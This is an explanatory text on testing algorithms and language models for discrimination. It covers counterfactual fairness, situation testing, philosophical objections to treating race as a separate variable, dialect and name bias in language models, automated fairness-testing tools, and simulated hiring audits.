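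That verdict depends on the assumed loss of 6. If the assumed loss were 3, her counterfactual income would be 49, the lender would reject her either way, and the same rule would be fair to her. The rule becomes unfair to her once the assumed loss reaches 4. The lender's records can't establish the loss, because a gap of 6 between women's and men's average incomes might partly reflect differences that sex did not cause. Even a correct average might not apply to her. If half of all women lose 12 and the other half lose nothing, the average loss is 6, but her counterfactual income is either 58 or 46. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

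The lender could satisfy the definition by adding 6 to every woman's income before it applies the cut-off. It would then approve a woman with an income of 46 and reject a man with the same income. Changing the gender label alone would now reverse the decision, and men could complain of disparate treatment. Kusner and colleagues accept that fairness in their sense may require using the attribute. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can avoid this by predicting accidents from both race and car color, because the formula then corrects for the color preference that is unrelated to aggression.

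Some decisions that few people would call unfair also count as unfair under this definition. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, repeat an example from the philosophical literature. A company needs a fluent Spanish speaker and gives applicants a language test. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test is counterfactually unfair to him. Kusner and colleagues allow for variants of their definition that permit some causal paths, such as the one from ethnicity to language skills, but then somebody has to decide which paths are acceptable.

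Loi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual difference is necessary for wrongful discrimination but not sufficient. In one of their cases, a company buys machinery that only workers at least 1.75 meters tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. A woman who had been male would probably have been tall enough to keep her job, so there is a counterfactual difference, but the purchase might still be justified if new safety rules required that machinery. In another case, only age predicts whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend, and male and female prisoners happen to differ in age for reasons unrelated to sex. Parole decisions based on age then favor one sex, but changing a prisoner's sex would not change her age or the decision. Loi and colleagues call this disparate impact without discrimination, and leave open whether it is unfair for some other reason.

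### Situation testing

*Situation testing* is a legal technique for comparing how a decision-maker treats similar people who differ in a protected attribute. Researchers have adapted it to search records of past decisions. If a woman complains about a rejection, the analyst finds, say, the 15 women and 15 men in the records whose other features most resemble hers. If the system rejected a larger share of the women than of the men, she may have a case for discrimination.

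With the invented lender she has none. The 15 women and the 15 men all earn about 46, and the lender rejected all of them. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that this comparison takes for granted whatever sex did to her income. Their version has four steps:

1. Use a causal model to calculate what the complainant's features would have been if she were a man. In the lender example, her income becomes 52.
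2. Find the women most similar to her as she is, with incomes around 46.
3. Find the men most similar to her counterfactual self, with incomes around 52.
4. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's.

The lender rejected all the women and approved all the men, so the difference in rejection rates is 1, the largest possible. Under the principle Alvarez and Ruggieri call "fairness given the difference", a woman who reached 46 despite a penalty should be compared with men at 52.

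Comparing groups also allows a confidence interval for the difference in rejection rates. If a system rejected 12 of the 15 women and 6 of the 15 men, the difference would be 0.40. Its one-sided 95 percent interval would start at about 0.13, which is above zero, so the difference would be statistically significant. Groups can also reveal a pattern that the individual comparison misses. A woman and her male counterfactual may both be rejected, which is counterfactually fair, but he may be close enough to the cut-off that several men like him were accepted.

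Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applications. They had built the penalty on women's salaries and savings into the data, so they knew their causal model was right. With groups of 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women and the counterfactual version flagged 288.

Alvarez and Ruggieri then used real records of 21,790 applicants to US law schools. They wrote the admission rule themselves, using a weighted sum of grades and test scores with a cut-off based on the typical entrant to Yale. The rule admitted 505 people. They also assumed the form of the causal model. The table shows how many applicants each method flagged with groups of 15. The last column counts people whose own rejection would have become an admission.

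| Ground of discrimination | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Sex | 77 | 78 | 56 |
| Race and sex, each separately | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Race and sex in combination | 14 | 130 | 113 |

The causal model multiplied the number of cases by almost eight for race but made almost no difference for sex, where ordinary situation testing found more statistically significant cases (57 against 43). The results probably differ because the fitted model gave sex much less influence over grades and scores than it gave race. The extra race cases are only as credible as that model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri say that no ground truth exists for it. They describe it as an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only or correct one.

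The last two rows are relevant to a legal dispute. A non-white woman suffers *multiple discrimination* if she is discriminated against as a non-white person and also, separately, as a woman. She suffers *intersectional discrimination* if she is discriminated against as a non-white woman, whether or not her race or gender alone would be enough. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognizes only multiple discrimination, and they think the difference between 8 cases and 130 supports legal scholars who want it to recognize both.

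The figures only partly support that. A case of multiple discrimination has to appear in both single tests, and the test for sex flagged only 78 women of any race, so the count could never have reached 130. About half of the non-white applicants were women, and 130 is about half of 256, so the intersectional test may mostly have recounted cases that the race test had found. But a court that required separate proof on both grounds would still reject most of these women's claims.

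### The objection that race is not a separate switch

Paired tests and counterfactual fairness share the idea that discrimination means an outcome caused by a protected attribute. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) credits audit studies with popularizing this idea and notes that US law invokes it too. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, and the philosopher Lily Hu think it rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out the case for race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend it to sex and to causal diagrams. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

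1. To attribute a decision to race alone, a tester must compare two candidates who are identical except for race.
2. Such candidates can exist only if a tester can alter race while every other feature keeps its meaning and its effects.
3. Race and sex are social categories, and they partly consist of the very things a tester would hold fixed, such as typical schooling, neighborhood, occupation and dress.
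4. Altering the sign of race or sex therefore alters what a candidate's other features mean to the person reading them.
5. So no experiment measures the effect of race alone, and a difference in treatment counts as discrimination only in light of a moral judgment about who ought to receive the same treatment.

*Modularity* is the requirement that one thing can change while the rest stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute it using a well-known case. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex directly to admission. Analysts then ask what would happen if an applicant's sex changed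 and the department did not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category, so an analyst cannot remove it and leave sex unchanged.

Religion makes the distinction easier to see. Belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic, not a cause of it. Yet a modular diagram would let an analyst replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple for every Catholic in the world without changing what "Catholic" means.

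Kohler-Hausmann applies the point to audits in which a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Because segregation left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, an employer may think less of the Black applicant's diploma and so not see the two applicants as equally qualified. The researcher could name a prestigious, mostly white school for both, or an integrated one, or add a test score, but none of these is neutral either. Similarly, having a man and a woman wear the same skirt to an interview doesn't make them equivalent candidates.

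Kohler-Hausmann calls audits "important and valuable", and thinks they persuade people because almost everyone agrees that applicants with matching credentials should get the same response. Where people disagree about that, knowing how an applicant of another race or gender would have been treated is less decisive. In the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a chance above 36 percent if Harvard had treated him as white and above 95 percent if it had treated him as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann thinks these figures, even if correct, do not establish that Harvard wronged him. The Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs in 2023.

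Some statisticians try to avoid the problem by saying an audit changes only the decision-maker's *perception* of race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) answer that perceiving someone's race brings many other beliefs with it. They discuss a study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their files were similar, and concluded that race had little effect. But if Black people are more likely to be arrested, a clean record is more surprising for a Black arrestee, so two identical files can give different information. Suppose prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of earlier arrests. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whether that is discrimination depends on whether prosecutors may discount arrests that resulted from discriminatory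 policing.

The same question arises for the newer language models that favored Black names. Gao and colleagues object to gaps in either direction because they assume that applicants with the same listed credentials should get the same answer. Many people would agree with that assumption, but the 24,024 pairs do not show that it is correct.

### Measuring a cue without a theory of race

Alvarez and Ruggieri think critics of counterfactual reasoning overlook that, in a correct causal model, changing a woman's sex also changes her salary, her savings and whatever else her sex affected. This answers the complaint that changing only the label ignores the effects of sex, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because a model that subtracts a fixed amount from women's incomes still treats sex and income as separate.

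The philosopher Naftali Weinberger gives a more direct reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023). He points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan changed a signal of race, not anyone's race, so they did not need to settle what race is. Similarly, buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a nearly indistinguishable forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the difference, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This experiment works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

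Weinberger makes the same point with an example that Kohler-Hausmann invented to argue the opposite. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss what matters, the status of Royals. Weinberger agrees that putting a cape on a commoner would not explain why Royals have privileges, but argues that it would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat Royals and commoners differently.

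The method works only if the signal tracks the category. The tester must replace a Black applicant's name with one he would plausibly have had if he were white, and employers must recognize the race each name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore surveyed the public about the names in their study. Sometimes a researcher can block the signal instead of changing it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial mix of drivers whom police stopped by day with the mix at night, assuming that officers cannot easily see a driver's race in the dark.

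The two sides agree on more than it first appears. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that a researcher could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but skips Mass, and then observe the decision. Weinberger grants that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. If a program rejects a résumé under the name Jamal and reliably passes it under the name Greg, the name changed the decision, whatever theory of race is correct. An auditor who calls the result racial discrimination adds two claims: that the program responded to the name as a sign of race, and that the two applicants were owed the same answer. Further experiments can test the first claim, but the second needs an argument. The measurement therefore remains valid, but the objection affects what auditors may conclude from it.

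In some cases, whether a test finds discrimination depends on the comparison the tester chooses. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If the tester changes only the employee's sex, the comparison is a woman married to a man, who would keep her job, so the test finds sex discrimination. If the tester also changes the spouse's sex to keep the marriage same-sex, the comparison is a woman married to a woman, who would be fired too, so the test finds none. Weinberger accepts that no fact about the employee determines which comparison is right. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men.

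Scholars also disagree about whether people who are mistaken for members of another group can suffer discrimination on that basis. If an employer rejects a white man in the mistaken belief that he is Black, Weinberger's account may imply that the man did not suffer racial discrimination, which Weinberger admits is controversial. Loi and colleagues also don't count people outside the group that a practice targets as victims of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite legal scholars who argue instead that the wrong lies in acting on the social meaning of race, whatever the victim's actual race. The fictitious applicants in an audit have no race, so the audit measures how a system responds to signals of race, and the dispute matters only when someone applies the result to real people.

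### What names and dialects signal

An auditor who swaps names changes more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class, and others that link such names to beliefs about criminal records. Replacing "Greg Baker" with a Chinese or Arabic name may also suggest a different nationality, religion or first language, and perhaps the need for a work visa. Names also suggest age, because they go out of fashion. The 1970s names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used suited young applicants in 2001, but people born in that decade are now around 50, so comparing an old list of names with a recent one would mix the effects of race and age.

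Whether these associations spoil a test depends on its purpose. If a program rejects Jamal because it associates his name with poverty, it still penalizes him for a name that signals his race, so the test is still valid for checking whether the program penalizes Black applicants. To explain why the program rejects him, the test would have to separate the effects of class and race.

Auditors can partly separate the effects of race and class by choosing several names for each combination of the two, or by stating the applicant's background. If a five-point gap between two sets of names shrank to two points once every résumé gave the same parental occupations, assumptions about class would probably account for much of the original gap. Some résumé experiments vary the names separately from the descriptive wording for a similar reason. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would warn that adding the same fact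 to two files can make the people described more alike in one respect but less alike in another. If a prosecutor reads that two men were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white man's presence there will seem surprising and the Black man's expected.

Dialect is a different kind of cue, because it runs through everything an applicant writes without mentioning race. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested its effect on language models with a method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same content in two dialects. They gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 short texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some pairs had the same meaning, such as "she be working late" and "she usually works late". The researchers then compared the models'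 descriptions of the writers and decisions about them.

The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the researchers explicitly mentioned Black people, the more recent models responded with mostly favorable adjectives, so a test that changed only the stated race would have missed the bias. Training on human feedback had improved the models' responses to explicit mentions of race but had not removed their reaction to dialect.

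The newest model in the study dates from 2023, so these results are out of date as evidence about particular products. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. The models tested were biased against dialect speakers in both the adjectives they chose and the decisions they made. In contrast to the earlier results, labeling a person as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the models text written in the dialect.

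This may be because developers trained their models to be careful about race but gave little thought to bias against Bavarians. Neither study shows how the models of late 2026 treat African American English, and the results for names reversed after GPT-3.5-turbo, which is a reason not to guess. To find out, an auditor has to run both the dialect test and the label test on the model in question and report the results separately.

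## Automatic generation of test inputs

A scoring model that reads ten fields, each with five possible values, accepts about 9.8 million different inputs. An auditor checking whether it ever treats men and women differently cannot write them all by hand. Twenty such fields allow about 95 trillion inputs, too many even for a computer to run through, and free text has no limit. Software therefore has to choose which inputs to try, and how it chooses affects what the auditor can conclude. Researchers developed most of the methods between 2017 and 2021 on models that are now obsolete, so the figures from those years illustrate how the methods behave, not how biased today's software is.

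### Random sampling

Call an input a *violation* if changing only the protected attribute changes the decision. To estimate how common violations are, an auditor can draw inputs at random, try each one with every value of the attribute, and count. If a share *p* of *r* random inputs are violations, then

margin of error = z × √(p(1 − p)/r)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so an auditor who knows nothing about the rate can plan for that case. For a margin of five percentage points,

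r = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.05² = 384.16

which rounds up to 385 inputs. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so 385 are enough whether the model accepts ten million inputs or 95 trillion.

However, a five-point margin is wide when violations are rare. If one input in 300 is a violation, a sample of 385 has about a 28 percent chance of containing none. The auditor needs a sample of about 900 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

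In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated this procedure in a tool called Themis, which needs only black-box access to the program. The user supplies the program, a description of its valid inputs, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis draws a random input, runs the program on it, and then tries other values of the chosen attributes while holding everything else fixed. As soon as one of these values changes the decision, Themis counts the input as a violation. After a minimum number of inputs, it starts checking the formula above, and it stops when the margin is small enough.

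Galhotra and colleagues call the resulting share the *causal discrimination score*. This is the simplest causal definition of fairness because it changes only the label, not anything the label might influence. For an attribute with two values, the score is the flip rate calculated over all possible inputs instead of a set of plausible applicants. They compare it with a *group discrimination score*, which is the highest selection rate of any group minus the lowest. In one of their examples, a lender approves a random 30 percent of purple applicants and the 30 percent of green applicants with the most savings. The group score is zero, even though the lender treats the two groups differently.

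The tests covered 20 programs that predicted people's income from US census data or their creditworthiness from German bank records. Twelve of the programs came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these, a decision tree designed to be fair by gender, had a group score of 0.52 percent and a causal score of 11.27 percent, so changing only the gender reversed the prediction for about one input in nine. That version was not designed to be fair by race, and its causal score for race was 38.40 percent. Programs with no fairness method typically discriminated less than those with one.

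Small differences between these scores mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that a causal score can never be lower than the matching group score, yet several of their published causal scores are lower, by as much as 1.7 points. Both scores are estimated from samples, and the discrepancy gives an idea of the error. The causal score also rises with the number of alternatives that Themis tries. One program scored 98.1 percent for country and race together, but this doesn't show that it decided almost everything by origin. An input counts if any other combination of country and race changes the prediction, and with so many combinations, it is easy to find one that does.

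Themis uses this property to run fewer tests. If a program exceeds the chosen threshold for race alone, it must also exceed the threshold for any set that includes race, such as race and age, so Themis skips those sets. In the experiments, this reduced the number of tests for causal scores by a factor of about 26 (geometric mean).

### Directed search

A developer who wants to repair a model needs many examples of its failures, and random sampling produces them slowly. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that searches for failures in two stages. The *global search* draws random inputs and keeps any violations. The *local search* starts from each violation, moves one unprotected field up or down by one step, and tests again. If the prediction for a 40-year-old who works 45 hours a week depends on gender, for example, Aequitas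 might next try a 41-year-old, and then one who works 44 hours.

Searching near known violations works because most models give similar answers to similar inputs, so inputs close to a violation are often violations too. The most effective version also adjusts its choices based on earlier results. If raising the age keeps producing violations, the search becomes more likely to pick the age field and raise it.

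Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predicted income from census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They separately estimated the true share of violations from uniform random samples.

| Classifier | Violations among inputs the directed search tried (%) | Estimated violations among all possible inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine built for fairness | 70.32 | 3.86 |
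| Ensemble of two classifiers | 37.90 | 7.73 |
| Random forest | 34.98 | 8.84 |
| Decision tree | 6.65 | 0.48 |
| Neural network | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 1.22 | 0.33 |

The classifier built for fairness has less than half as many violations as the random forest, but the directed search makes it look twice as bad. Its violations may lie closer together, which would make them easier to find once the search has found one.

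The first column can't be used to estimate the second because it depends on how a search divides its tests between random inputs and inputs near known violations. Suppose a model reads only income and debt, each with 100 possible values, and its violations fill a single block of 10 by 10. That is 100 violations among 10,000 inputs, or 1 percent. A search that begins with 300 random inputs will find about three of them, and it might find the rest by trying another 200 inputs nearby. It would then have found 100 violations in 500 tests, or 20 percent. If it had found the same violations after beginning with only 100 random inputs, the figure would be 33 percent.

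Researchers in this field mostly accept this trade-off. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023), an overview of such tools, says they aim to find as many discriminatory inputs as possible, and *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey with the same title as the Themis article, reports that most of them use the same two stages. A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem, because if the random stage finds no violation, the local stage has no starting point, and the result is only as good as a random sample of that size.

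An auditor who can see a neural network's weights can search far more efficiently. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called ADF that uses the network's *gradient*, a measure of how much the output would change if each field changed slightly. ADF starts from real records. In the global stage, it changes unprotected fields in whichever direction pushes the predictions for the two members of a pair apart, until they get different decisions. In the local stage, it changes the fields that affect the predictions least, so that the new pairs still get different decisions. On the census data, with gender as the protected attribute, ADF found 47,644 violations and Aequitas found 2,930. Across six such comparisons, 41 percent of the distinct inputs ADF tried were violations, compared with 18 percent for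 Aequitas.

Developers can add the violations to the training data and retrain the model. When Udeshi and colleagues did this, the estimated share of violations fell from 0.48 to 0.027 percent for the decision tree, but only from 3.86 to 2.89 percent for the classifier built for fairness. Each added example also needs a label, and a violation shows only that two answers should have matched, not which was right. Udeshi and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several classifiers, which would help little if the classifiers had all learned the same bias.

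### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software testers call a source of correct answers an *oracle*. No one has an oracle for who deserves a loan. *Metamorphic testing* doesn't need one, because it checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.73 but does know that sin(−x) = −sin(x), so if the program's outputs for 0.73 and −0.73 break that rule, the program contains an error.

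A paired test for bias is a metamorphic test that requires the two outputs to be equal. Like the test for sines, it can miss wrong outputs. A lender that rejected everybody would pass every paired test, just as a program that returned zero for every number would pass the sine test.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this method to language software with a tool called CheckList. Its tests include *invariance tests*, which make a change that should not affect the output, and *directional tests*, which make a change that should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same approach to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

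In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets addressed to airlines to test commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rated the sentiment of a text as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing one person's name with another, such as Sharon with Erin, changed the result for 15.1 percent of tweets in Google's program, 9.1 percent in Amazon's and 2.4 percent in Microsoft's. In a directional test, Google's program rated 34.6 percent of the tweets as more positive after the researchers added a plainly negative sentence such as "You are lame."

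They also added random web addresses and user handles, which changed Amazon's result 24.8 percent of the time, more often than changing names did. An auditor who saw only the figure for names might have suspected bias, when the program was probably sensitive to small changes of any kind. A program can have this problem even if it always gives the same answer to the same text, so auditors need a baseline from irrelevant changes as well as one from repeating identical inputs.

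Directional tests can also detect a kind of bias that a simple name swap misses. Adding a relevant qualification to a résumé should never lower its score, and it should help equally under any name. A program could give a weak résumé the same score under two names, but raise the score less under one of them when the same degree is added. Similarly, employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment rewarded stronger résumés mainly under white-sounding names.

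The method applies to failures that have nothing to do with bias. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used it on neural networks that steer a car from camera images. A car should follow much the same path through a bend in fog as in sunshine, so adding fog or rain to an image should hardly change the steering angle. Demanding exactly the same angle would raise too many false alarms, because several angles are usually safe. They therefore required that

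(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ̂ is the angle that a human driver chose, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. A small value produces false alarms and a large one misses real errors. This version does need some right answers, in the form of the human driver's angles, but it reuses them for any number of altered images.

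Tian and colleagues found thousands of errors in three networks that had placed well in a public competition. Rotating an image by 30 degrees might change the correct steering angle, so they counted broken relations as errors only for changes such as small rotations, fog and rain, which should leave the correct angle about the same. Every metamorphic test relies on an assumption of this kind, and in bias tests it is that the two applicants deserve the same answer.

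### Generating text

The oldest way to produce test sentences in bulk is a *template*, a sentence with blanks that software fills with every combination of words from prepared lists. Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I am a [group] [noun]" to make sentences such as "I am a black woman." The three commercial programs correctly rated all of them neutral. BERT, a research model that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on film reviews, always gave a negative rating when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and a positive one when it was Asian or straight. They add that passing shows only that the commercial programs are not unfair enough to fail a very simple test, not that they are fair.

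Another template exposed a stereotype in a question-answering model. Given a text such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly named the man 89.1 percent of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly named the woman 3.2 percent of the time. When the job was secretary, it wrongly named the woman 60.5 percent of the time and the man 4.0 percent.

Templates make it easy to produce many cases, but deciding what to test may matter more. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people experienced with language software two hours to find faults in a program. Those who worked without help wrote about 7 cases per test and found 2.2 significant faults on average. Those who had a list of abilities to check wrote 5 cases per test and found 5.5 faults. Those who had both the list and templates wrote 198 cases per test and found 6.2 faults.

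Real text is more varied than any template. In a 2021 account of its own tool, IBM Research called the output of templates "very rigid". One alternative is *word substitution*, in which software finds words in real documents that refer to a protected group and replaces them. Zhang and colleagues did this with online comments to test classifiers that detect abuse, using 160 possible values for country alone. Their tool also replaced other words with near-synonyms to search for violations in similar text.

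IBM's tool used GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite whole sentences. For example, it could turn "My friend lives in beautiful London" into "My friend lives in majestic downtown Chicago". This is more natural than a filled-in blank, but it changes the city and the adjective and adds a word, so a tester could not tell which change affected the result. The method also took a lot of computation for sentences longer than about 15 words.

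*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to produce a complete correspondence audit. All but one of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They want to make audits cheap enough to repeat whenever a company retrains its software. The models first write résumés that give no sign of the candidate's identity, some for candidates suited to the job and some for candidates who are not. They then add one cue at a time, for sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. The unsuitable candidates are included to test whether a cue can advance someone who should be rejected.

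Their example covers 5 jobs and 100 base candidates, with 10 versions of each candidate, one neutral and nine with a cue. A model ranked the candidates by how closely each résumé matched the job description, and the researchers applied nine measures of fairness and ranking quality to every version, which gave 90 results. No cue changed scores, or the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist, by more than the tolerance the researchers had set. Two other measures, the average change in rank and the quality of the ranking, gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral version, which contained no cue, so it cannot be a sign of bias.

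The example is too small to show that the ranking model is fair. If decisions flipped as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's did in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, a test with 100 independent pairs could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more, which is over three times the gap found for GPT-3.5-turbo. But generating more résumés would cost little, which is the main advantage of the approach.

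### Unrealistic inputs and accidental changes

Udeshi and colleagues write that Aequitas produces no false positives. This is true by their definition, because the classifier does give a different answer when the sex changes, but the input may not match any real person. The census data include a field for family position, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only a wife's sex produces a male wife. Data from the 1990s contain almost no such people, so the model had almost no examples to learn from, and its prediction is little evidence of how it treats real women and men.

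Random sampling creates even stranger people because it draws each field separately. A sample might include a 17-year-old widower with a doctorate. Themis's figure of 11.27 percent is therefore the share of possible inputs, each counted once, whose result depends on gender. The share among actual applicants could be much higher or lower.

Galhotra and colleagues note that education is correlated with age, so changing one without the other may produce an unrealistic person. They propose also measuring *apparent discrimination* by calculating the same scores on inputs that represent the program's real users. But they warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Realistic inputs are better for a regulator who wants to know how many people a lender has harmed. A developer may care about unusual inputs too, since next year's applicants could differ from this year's.

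Tools can automatically rule out some unrealistic inputs. ADF keeps every value within its permitted range, which excludes an age of 300 but not a teenage widower. It also starts from real records, which keeps more of the original person's details intact. Unrealistic images are harder to rule out. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that filters like those in DeepTest cannot reproduce complex weather, so a network might fail on artificial fog but handle real fog, or the reverse.

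With text, the greater danger is a realistic input that has changed in the wrong way. Suppose software replaces "Black" with "white" throughout an application from someone with a black belt in karate. The new version gives the applicant a white belt, which turns an expert into a beginner, and the usual automatic checks would not detect the error. Zhang and colleagues measured how far their altered comments had moved from the originals, using the number of changed words (3.13 on average) and several scores for similarity of wording and meaning. Such scores are good at detecting garbled text, but a single changed word barely lowers them, even if it alters an important fact.

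A language model asked to add a disability to a résumé might also make subtler changes, such as adding a sentence about overcoming adversity or dropping a demanding job. Older correspondence audits did not face this risk, according to Yashwant and colleagues. To address it, they write the qualifications first and add the cue in a separate step, with an instruction to leave the qualifications alone. They also recommend using one company's model to write the résumés and a different family of models to judge them, because a model may prefer text in its own style.

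The generated inputs have to be checked, because a model told to change only the cue may change something else. When the cue is a name or a pronoun, software can compare the two versions word by word and flag any other difference. Almost every word may differ if the change is to dialect or a whole paragraph, so people have to judge whether both versions describe equally good candidates, preferably without knowing what the audit is testing.

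The standard must be high because the biases auditors look for are small. If 3 percent of generated pairs accidentally made the female candidate less qualified, and the model under test correctly rejected her each time, the audit would show a three-point gap against women. That is about as large as the widest racial gap Gao and colleagues found in any of their 14 models.

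## Testing in simulated scenarios

The tests described so far change a system's input and record one answer. A simulation also creates the situation in which the system makes its decision. It may give a model a role and several decisions to make about the same person, let earlier decisions affect later data, generate faces for a camera system to analyze, or simulate a user who responds to the system. Each addition brings the test closer to real use but also adds an assumption about the world, which can create or hide a bias if it is wrong.

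### A simulated hiring process

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, simulated part of a recruiter's work. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés from a public collection, with a male and a female version for each of six groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a note about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a woman might be described as an "empathetic" professional whose colleagues call her caring and supportive, and a man as a "decisive" one whose colleagues call him confident and ambitious.

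Five language models processed every version in two roles, first as a regular recruiter who often relies on intuition under time pressure and then as a senior expert with fairness training. Each role involved five requests per version: three salary estimates, each under a different instruction, a list of ten suggested jobs and a short recommendation. The planned total was 2,484 × 12 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 1,490,400 requests. No answer fed into a later request, so the experiment cannot show whether one biased decision leads to another.

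When told to consider the entire profile, every model in both roles gave the male versions a higher average salary. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the female average, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

Some of that gap may reflect the seniority of the roles described rather than sex. The leadership phrases for men included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", while those for women included "people manager" and "team lead", and a recruiter might reasonably expect a board committee chair to earn more. Keita and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on Black and white versions of 300 résumés. This time they also paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female descriptions, and female ones with the male descriptions. They tested four models, as OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate, as a percentage of the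 average for the original female versions. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

| Model | Role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Regular recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Regular recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
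| Llama | Regular recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Regular recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for 32 to 59 percent of the gap. Those four cases are the study's best evidence of sex bias. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions accounted for the whole gap.

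The results for the other two outputs differed. The top five jobs suggested for a man and for a woman with the same résumé had few titles in common, but this may not reflect bias. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists for a man and a woman overlapped as much as two lists it gave for the same person when an identical request was repeated. The first job on the list was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men, but the leadership phrases could account for that.

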